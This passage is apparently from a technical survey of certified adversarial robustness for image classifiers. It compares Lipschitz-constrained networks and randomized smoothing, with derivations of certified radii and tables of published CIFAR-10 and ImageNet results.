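Suppose the score vector moves by a distance r. The margin between the correct class and a rival shrinks the most when the correct class's score drops by r/√2 and the rival's rises by r/√2, which lowers the margin by √2·r. A perturbation of length ε therefore lowers the margin by at most √2·L·ε, and the answer cannot change as long as

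ε < m(x) / (√2 · L).

For example, with L = 1 and a margin of 0.4, the certified radius is 0.4/√2, or about 0.283. Papers on these networks usually report certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. An image with a margin of 0.4 is barely certified at 72/255 and is not certified at 108/255, which requires a margin of about 0.6.

These radii are small. A change of length 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about two thirds of one pixel intensity level. Because the norm is different, the accuracies below are not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ results for interval-trained networks.

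One run per test image gives the whole certified curve, because the certified accuracy at ε is the share of images whose margin exceeds √2·L·ε. There are no time-outs, but the certified radius can be smaller than the true radius. The linear classifier from the first section has a margin of 3x₁ − 4x₂, and its true ℓ2 radius at (1, 0.5) is 0.2. If its two scores are 1.5x₁ − 2x₂ and −1.5x₁ + 2x₂, L is about 3.54 and the certified radius is exactly 0.2. If the scores are 3x₁ − 4x₂ and 0, the margin is the same, but L is 5 and the certified radius falls to about 0.14.

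A large margin does not guarantee a large certified radius if L is also large. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero at a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. The other network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning L is at most 1, so a margin of only 0.34 is enough to certify its radius of 0.24.

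### Why orthogonal layers keep the bound tight

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1.

In ordinary networks this product can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, explain that each layer stretches one direction the most, and that this direction usually differs between layers. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. After ten such pairs the product is about a million, and the certified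 radius is about a millionth of what the true constant would give.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) describes a better estimate, nearly ten times smaller than the product. In its MNIST experiment, using the product certified barely 1% of the digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

Orthogonal layers avoid the problem. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. A chain of such layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, equal to the product of the layers' constants. ReLUs would still shrink some vectors by setting negative values to zero, so many designs instead use MaxMin, which takes values in pairs and puts the larger one first, preserving the vector's length.

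Researchers have found several ways to train such layers:

- AOL, the method of Prach and Lampert, starts from an unrestricted matrix P and divides column i by the square root of Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij. The result never has a constant above 1. Unless the columns are orthogonal, the division shrinks some vectors more than necessary, so training favours nearly orthogonal matrices.
- BRO layers, introduced by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. This is orthogonal for any V with linearly independent columns, and with a single column it is a mirror reflection. V can be much smaller than W, which saves time and memory.
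- Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, adjust the orthogonal matrix itself. Each training step multiplies it by a small rotation, and a correction after every pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts that move some of the values one position across the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Without the shifts, the network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

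Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have proposed replacements, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Where the accuracy is lost

Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant does not limit which answers it can give. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any answer. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. But dividing the scores also shrinks the margins, so the certified radii do not grow.

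The certified radius equals the true one only if the margin falls as fast as the Lipschitz bound allows, all the way to the decision boundary. The network must then represent the distance to the boundary as well as the boundary itself. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) reports Leino's argument that this takes more capacity than learning a boundary that is robust but not certifiable.

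The loss function determines how training uses a network's capacity. Once an ordinary network classifies every training image correctly, it can bring the cross-entropy loss close to zero by scaling up its scores. The Lipschitz bound limits this scaling in a 1-Lipschitz network, so even easy images keep contributing to the loss, and widening their margins competes with correcting errors on hard images.

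The balance depends on the temperature t, a number that divides the scores before the loss is computed. With two classes, the loss on an image with margin m becomes log(1 + e^(−m/t)). Suppose a network has to choose between two sets of margins on three training images:

| Margins on the three images | Total loss at t = 1 | Total loss at t = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, −0.1 | 1.43 | 2.13 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.13 |

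At t = 1, training favours the first set, which misclassifies the third image but certifies the other two up to a radius of 0.64. At t = 0.05, it favours the second set, which classifies all three correctly but certifies none of them at 72/255.

Béthune and colleagues analyze both extremes of t, although they define temperature as its inverse. As t grows, only the average margin matters. They prove that the classifier with the largest average margin can be wrong on nearly half of all inputs, even when the two classes do not overlap. As t approaches zero, the network approaches the highest accuracy it can reach on the training data. They attribute part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks to the default setting, t = 1. With a tuned loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

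Prach and Lampert subtract a number, called the offset, from the correct class's score before computing the loss. This trains the network toward a margin at least as large as the offset, and an offset of √2·ε corresponds to a target certified radius of ε. They trained the smallest AOL network on CIFAR-10 with five offsets, changing the temperature in proportion to the offset.

| Radius aimed at | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
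|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

Each of the first four settings has the highest certified accuracy at some radius, so their curves cross even though the architecture is the same. The best result at each radius came from aiming for a radius roughly two to four times as large. Aiming for 16 is worse than aiming for 4 in every column, so increasing the target margin stops helping past a certain point.

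### The Lipschitz constant as a setting

Changing L has the same effect as changing the temperature, because a network with L = 4 can produce the same scores as a 1-Lipschitz network with its scores multiplied by 4. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with different fixed values of L.

| L | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 0.5 |
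|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 47.45% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 51.80% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 46.14% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 41.93% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 32.76% |

Going from L = 1 to L = 4 improves all three figures, so the trade-off begins only above L = 1. Part of the fall in certified accuracy at larger L comes from the certificate rather than the network. At L = 128, fewer than 1% of images can be certified at a radius of 0.141, but the network withstands AutoAttack on about a third of all images at a radius of 0.5. Many of the uncertified images are therefore probably robust at the smaller radius.

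The standard deviation of certified accuracy over three training runs was at most 0.27 points for the networks in the table. Their certified accuracy therefore depended far less on the random seed than that of the conventionally trained MNIST networks, whose certified fractions varied by more than 20 points.

LiST adjusts L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35, with 86.59% clean and 34.52% certified accuracy. Adding an offset to the loss lowered clean accuracy to 76.93% and raised certified accuracy to 63.06%, so matching confidence to accuracy does not by itself determine the trade-off. *LipSSD* (2026) uses temperature in the same way for networks that locate objects in images.

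### Is capacity the limit?

Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant has too little capacity to widen its margins indefinitely. They prove a lower bound on a training loss that penalizes margins below a target. The bound is the error rate on new data, minus twice the networks' capacity, minus a sampling term. Capacity measures how well such networks can fit random labels, and it is at most the Lipschitz bound L times the average length of an input vector, divided by the target margin.

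With realistic numbers, the theorem does not show that capacity is small. CIFAR-10 images have an average length above 10, so for L = 1 and a target margin of 0.4, the limit on capacity is above 25. The loss never exceeds 1, so the resulting lower bound is negative and rules nothing out. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert) also gives evidence against a shortage of capacity on small datasets. It reports that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit their training images robustly and fail mainly on new ones.

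The argument did lead to a useful loss function, logit annealing, which multiplies the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class after subtracting an offset. With β = 2, for example, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and one with p = 0.5 keeps 25%. Images with wide margins therefore have little influence on training, which leaves more capacity for the others.

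On CIFAR-100, logit annealing raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy to 0.284. An earlier loss that rewards wider margins on every correctly classified image reached 0.275, but the radii varied more between images. On ImageNet, switching an existing network to logit annealing raised clean accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8% and certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 16.9% to 18.7%. On CIFAR-10, the larger BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, gained 0.6 points of clean accuracy but lost 0.5 points of certified accuracy at 108/255.

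### Crossing curves on CIFAR-10

The table compares the three designs on CIFAR-10, without generated training images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

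The larger LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 13.4 points higher than AOL's, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 is 5.7 points lower. If we draw straight lines between the reported points, the two curves cross near 83/255.

The choice of loss could explain why AOL overtakes LipNeXt at 108/255. Prach and Lampert trained AOL with a loss offset chosen for radius 1, more than twice the largest radius in the table, and a smaller offset raised their network's clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt trained for larger radii. Such a network would show whether AOL's advantage comes from its layers or its loss.

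Quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 2.0 points, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on the training images does not carry over to new ones. They expected more training data to help.

### What generated images add

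With generated images in the training set, the same 256-million-parameter LipNeXt improved at every radius, and a larger version improved further.

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million, no generated images | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million, with generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

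The gain from generated images grows with the radius, from 3.2 points of clean accuracy to 11.6 points of certified accuracy at 108/255. BRONet, with 4 million generated images, also gains more at the larger radius, 12.0 points at 108/255 compared with 5.6 points of clean accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues found a smaller gain with LOT, an older orthogonal design, which reached 69.05% certified accuracy at 36/255, about 4 points above the previous best.

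*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) suggests that generated images may help because they are easier to classify, having found that networks learn them faster than real photographs. With a smaller share of hard images in the training set, training could focus more on widening margins. Generated images cannot replace real ones, however, because training on them alone gave worse results.

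The largest LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 92.7%, close to the 92.95% that Chiron and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet-18. But the ResNet-18 is much smaller and was trained without generated images. An ordinary network with LipNeXt's resources would probably be more accurate, so certification at 36/255 probably still lowers clean accuracy.

### What scale adds on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radius 36/255 and radius 1, the usual radius in work on randomized smoothing. They trained with radii up to 1.5 times the test radius. LiResNet in the table is an earlier Lipschitz design.

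| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | none | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | none | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of BRONet with generated images, but its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's, and its clean accuracy is more than twice as high. LipNeXt still trades accuracy for radius. With the same number of parameters, training it for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowers its clean accuracy by 16 points.

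To isolate the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained 32-layer networks of different widths on 400 of the ImageNet classes and certified them at radius 1.

| Width | Clean | Certified | Certified share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 57% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 56% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 57% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 58% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 58% |

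Clean and certified accuracy both rise with every increase in width, so scale moves the Pareto front outwards. However, the share of correct answers that can be certified barely changes, so wider networks certify more images mainly because they classify more of them correctly. Training on generated images, by contrast, raised the certifiable share on CIFAR-10 from 51% to 62% at a radius of 108/255 for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt.

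Adding layers helped less than adding width. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 64 layers added 1.2 points of clean accuracy and 0.7 points of certified accuracy. Going from 64 to 128 layers added another 0.5 points of clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy by 0.1 points.

These experiments do not show whether larger networks lose less accuracy to certification, because Hu and colleagues report no results for unconstrained networks of the same sizes. If unconstrained networks gain as much clean accuracy from the extra width as certifiable ones do, the gap between the two stays the same.

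## How does randomized smoothing trade accuracy for radius?

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by taking a majority vote of the network's predictions on many noisy copies of it. The more one-sided the vote, the larger the ℓ2 radius within which the answer cannot change. The proof works for any network, including those far too large for a verifier to handle, but it holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Heavier noise permits larger radii but makes the network misclassify more images.

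### From a vote to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, the base classifier. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and ask which class f is most likely to return. That class is the answer of the smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + η) = c), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

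Let p be the probability of the winning class. If p is above one half, g gives the same answer for every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.64 at p = 0.9. The radius rises to 1.16 at p = 0.99 and is zero at p = 0.5.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f. There may be an adversarial example for f very close to x, but a few such points hardly affect the vote, because most of the noisy samples lie much further from x. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has a length of σ√3072, or about 28, which is 24 times the radius of 1.16.

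### Why the theorem holds

Suppose we know only that f classifies 90% of the noisy copies of x as "cat". If an attacker shifts the input by δ, the noisy copies shift with it, so points far in the direction of δ become more common among them and points on the opposite side become rarer. The share classified as "cat" therefore falls the most if f assigns "cat" to every point on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, the side that δ points away from.

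The worst case is therefore a linear classifier, for which we can calculate the loss. Along any single direction, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so a flat boundary with a share p of the copies behind it lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the input toward the boundary by ‖δ‖ leaves a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.4 leaves "cat" with at least 68% of the vote, and one of length 0.64 leaves it with at least 50%. The limit is the same in every direction because the noise spreads equally in all directions. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no certificate based on p alone can cover any perturbation longer than R, because the base classifier might be the worst case.

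The certificate is exact for the linear classifier from the first section, whose boundary lies 0.2 from the input (1, 0.5). With σ = 0.5, the classifier labels Φ(0.4), or 65.5%, of the noisy copies correctly, so R = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. For example, a classifier with one input value might output "dog" between −0.52 and 0.52 and "cat" everywhere else. At x = 0 with σ = 1, it labels about 60% of the noisy inputs "cat", which certifies a radius of 0.25. But moving x in either direction makes "dog" less likely, so the smoothed classifier outputs "cat" everywhere.

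### Sampling, abstentions and the cliff

No formula gives p for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program runs f on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 new noisy copies to count how often f returns that class. From the count it computes a lower bound on p that holds with probability 1 − α, usually with α = 0.001, and uses the bound in place of p. If the bound is no higher than one half, the program abstains and the image does not count as certified.

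For example, if 99,000 of 100,000 copies vote for the class, the lower bound is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 1.145, instead of the 1.163 that the observed share of 99% would give. If 990 of 1,000 copies vote for the class, the share is the same, but the bound is about 0.976 and the radius is only 0.99.

The program has at most a one in a thousand chance of issuing a false certificate for a given image. On a test set of 10,000 images, it would therefore issue at most ten false certificates on average, or 0.1% of the images. Cohen and colleagues corrected one of their curves for this and found a negligible difference.

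Even a unanimous vote cannot establish that p is 1. With n unanimous votes the lower bound is α^(1/n), which limits the radius.

| Noisy copies per image | Largest certifiable radius (α = 0.001) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Every certified-accuracy curve for a smoothed classifier therefore drops abruptly to zero at some radius. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, no image can be certified beyond a radius of 0.95, however robust the classifier is. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies per image.

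The formula certifies nothing when the winning class has less than half the vote. A sharper version of the theorem also uses the runner-up's share p₂, and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). With σ = 0.5, shares of 45% and 20% give a radius of 0.18. The statistics are harder because the runner-up is not known in advance. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, report that earlier work divided the permitted error α incorrectly, and give a counterexample. Dividing α among all the classes is safe, but it loosens the bounds when there are 1,000 classes. Delattre and colleagues therefore pool the rarer classes, which reduces the number of bounds.

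### What a prediction costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on a single GPU. Small devices are much slower. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 691 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for a compact network on a Raspberry Pi 4.

A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies. The program abstains if the vote is too close to identify the winner with the chosen confidence. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the program took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it took 15 seconds, was right on 69% and abstained on 1%.

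No perturbation inside the certified ball can change the smoothed classifier's answer, but an attacker can choose one near the edge that brings the vote close to a tie, so that the program often abstains. If such abstentions matter, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the top class keeps a clear lead.

### More noise, larger radii, lower accuracy

If p stayed the same, doubling σ would double every certified radius. But a larger σ lowers p, because the noise hides more of the details that distinguish one class from another. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes each colour value by half the range from black to white.

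The base network also has to learn from noisy images, because ordinary training data includes nothing like them. Cohen and colleagues trained with the same σ they used for smoothing, and found that certified accuracy fell when the two values differed. The table shows their results on ImageNet.

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
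| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros for σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 come from the sampling cap. Below the cap, the smaller σ is better at every radius in the table. At radius 1.5, σ = 0.5 certifies 29% of images and σ = 1.0 certifies 26%, even though 1.5 is close to the 1.9 limit for σ = 0.5. Increasing σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 13 points and adds certificates only at radii that σ = 0.5 can barely certify or cannot certify.

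### Classes that shrink under noise

Some classes lose more accuracy than others. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks with noise and measured the accuracy of each class. The last two columns give the mean certified radius, first with misclassified images counted as zero and then for correctly classified images only.

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Mean radius, all images | Mean radius, correct images |
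|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The accuracy gap between the best and worst classes grows from 26 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.0, one network classified 68% of ships correctly but only 22% of cats. The mean radius over all images stops rising past σ = 0.5 because the additional errors offset the larger radii of the images still classified correctly.

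Mohapatra and colleagues trace the imbalance to the shape of the region the base classifier assigns to each class. If a flat boundary separates two classes, smoothing does not move it. A region with the other class on both sides shrinks, because noise can carry an image out of it in either direction. Suppose one class occupies the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 on a line and another class occupies the rest. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 narrows the first class to between about −0.47 and 0.47. Above σ = 0.74 the class disappears, because more than half the noisy copies of even the central point fall outside the original interval.

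Regions closed on all sides fare much worse in high dimensions. If a class region in CIFAR-10's input space were a ball, it would survive smoothing only if it contained half the noisy copies of its centre. At σ = 0.5, this requires a radius of about 27.7, which is enough to enclose every possible image. Real class regions are not balls, but the calculation suggests why smoothing reduces accuracy more for cats, which may have close neighbours in many directions, than for ships.

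Training on noise reduces the problem but does not remove it. When Mohapatra and colleagues applied smoothing with σ = 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 network trained only on clean images, the network gave nearly the same answer for every noisy image, so more than three quarters of the classes had an accuracy of zero and the best had 98%.

### Removing the noise first

Better training and removing noise before classification have both raised certified accuracy since 2019. In diffusion denoised smoothing, a method from 2023, a diffusion model estimates the clean image in a single step, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The two networks together act as the base classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the certificate remains valid even if the denoiser makes mistakes.

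The table shows the best ImageNet result at each radius from three sources. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods designed for smoothing. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) measured a diffusion denoiser at σ = 0.5 and 1.0. No single network reaches all the figures in a row, because each radius has its own best σ.

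| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Training designed for smoothing | 65.3% | 55.8% | 44.0% | 37.8% | 27.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 24.0% |

At radius 1.0, the denoiser certifies 52.4% of images, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt network, whose certificates hold with certainty. Part of the gain over 2019 comes from larger networks. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, whereas Cohen and colleagues used the much smaller ResNet-50.

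The denoiser's advantage disappears at larger radii. Part of the reason may be that Sun, Mao and Vechev used only 10,000 noisy copies per image, a tenth of the usual number, which lowers the cap on the certified radius at σ = 0.5 from 1.9 to 1.6. But on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0, the denoiser certifies 19.3% of images at radius 1.0, while the network that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images certifies 22%. The number of copies explains little of that gap, because the radius is far below the cap. Under such heavy noise, the denoiser probably fills in much of the image with details that weren't in the original, which can cause the classifier to mislabel it.

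### Choosing the noise for each image

The σ that gives the largest certified radius varies from image to image. Dual Randomized Smoothing therefore uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and a second to classify the image with the chosen noise.

Letting σ depend on the input can invalidate the proof. For example, an image might receive σ = 0.5 and a certified radius of 1.16, but a perturbation of length 0.3 could make the first classifier assign σ = 1.0 instead. The perturbed image then goes to a different smoothed classifier, and the original vote gives no guarantee about that classifier's prediction. Sun, Mao and Vechev prove that the certificate holds as long as σ stays constant throughout the certified ball.

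They ensure this by also certifying the choice of σ. If the choice cannot change within a radius R_σ and the class cannot change within a radius R_c for that σ, the final radius is the smaller of the two. Either certificate could be false, so their error probabilities add. Each certificate uses α = 0.0005 to keep the total at 0.001.

The reported gains are over Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies σ. On CIFAR-10, the relative gains are 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, or 6.1, 5.7 and 3.4 percentage points.

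| CIFAR-10, diffusion denoiser | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 21.3% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 24.7% | 12.5% | 6.7% |

A fixed σ of 0.5 certifies more images than the dual method at every reported radius up to 1.25, even though only the dual method's classifier received extra training for the task. The dual method certifies more from 1.5 onwards, but few images can be certified at those radii. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, the dual method certifies 48.0% of images, Multiscale 41.0%, and a fixed σ of 0.5 52.4%. At radius 2.0, the dual method certifies 17.0%, less than either Multiscale or a fixed σ of 1.0.

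The dual method mainly helps when one classifier has to cover a wide range of radii. For a single radius, a well-chosen fixed σ is usually better. Certification is also faster with a fixed σ, at 14.1 seconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 22.6 for the dual method.

### Replacing the samples with a linear model

Lin and colleagues try to avoid most of the computation that sampling requires. Their Laplace-Bridged Smoothing runs the network once and approximates the network's response to noise with a linear function, based on the network's slope at the original image. Under this approximation, Gaussian noise in the input produces Gaussian class scores. The method converts the distribution of these scores into a Dirichlet distribution over lists of class probabilities. It then draws 100,000 lists, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and computes a lower confidence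 bound from the count. This bound replaces p in Cohen and colleagues' formula.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, Lin and colleagues report 85.4% accuracy at radius zero and 75.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, taking 0.7 seconds per image. The method does not prove robustness, although they describe these results as formal guarantees. The theorem requires a lower bound on how often the real network gives the winning answer under noise. The confidence bound covers only the error from drawing a finite number of lists, and drawing more lists does not correct a wrong approximation.

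Lin and colleagues don't bound the error of the linear approximation. They justify the approximation for small perturbations, but at σ = 0.5 the noise has a length of about 28. Their main theorem bounds a different error, which comes from replacing the Gaussian scores with a Dirichlet distribution. That bound contains a constant whose value they don't state, and the certified radius doesn't account for it.

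Their own results indicate that most of the certificates are false. A radius-zero certificate means that the network classifies more than half the noisy copies of an image correctly. Standard smoothing, using real noisy copies and networks trained without noise, could confirm this for only 8.4% of images. If both methods used the same network and test images, the radius-zero certificates are false for at least 77% of images. The 8.4% also fits the collapse that Mohapatra and colleagues observed, since a network that gives every image the same label is right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.

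### Average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often report the average certified radius, which is the area under the certified-accuracy curve and counts misclassified images as zero. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these customized the base network and claimed the best results to date, and seven of the ten based the claim on this average alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

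A classifier that always gives the same answer can score arbitrarily high on this measure. Its vote is unanimous on every image, so only the number of samples limits its certified radius on the images it gets right. Sun and colleagues compare it with a classifier that has p = 0.9 on every image, using two equally common classes and σ = 1.

| Noisy copies per image | Always the same answer | p = 0.9 on every image |
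|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of copies grows, although the classifiers themselves stay the same. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead. It scores 1.9 with the usual 100,000 copies, while the other classifier can never exceed 1.28, however many copies are used.

Increasing σ also raises the constant classifier's score, because noise does not change its output. It classifies a tenth of CIFAR-10 images correctly and would score 0.88 with σ = 2.3. The highest score that Sun and colleagues report for any trained network is 0.844, with σ = 1.0. Comparing methods at the same σ prevents them from raising their scores this way, but a deeper problem remains.

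The problem is that Φ⁻¹(p) rises steeply near p = 1. With 100,000 noisy copies, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. This adds as much to the average radius as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another image, which would turn an error into a correct, certified answer. Raising p from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing, because an image has no certified radius unless p exceeds 0.5.

Sun and colleagues found that training methods with high averages did worse on hard images. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.5. CAT-RS had the highest average before their work.

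| Training method | Average radius | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

CAT-RS loses 6.4 points of clean accuracy and gains 14.8 points of certified accuracy at radius 1.0. All the specialized methods leave more images with p near zero than plain noise training does. CAT-RS also gives easy images more influence during training. The average gradient from images with p above one half was 4.28 times that from the other images under CAT-RS, compared with 0.45 times under plain noise training.

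To test whether neglecting hard images is enough to raise the average certified radius, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that neglects them deliberately. Partway through training, it discards the images with low p. It then samples images with large certified radii more often and searches for noise that the network still misclassifies. At σ = 0.5, the method roughly matched CAT-RS. At σ = 1.0, it raised the average from 0.815 to 0.844 while keeping only 58% of the training images. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier methods' gain over plain noise training.

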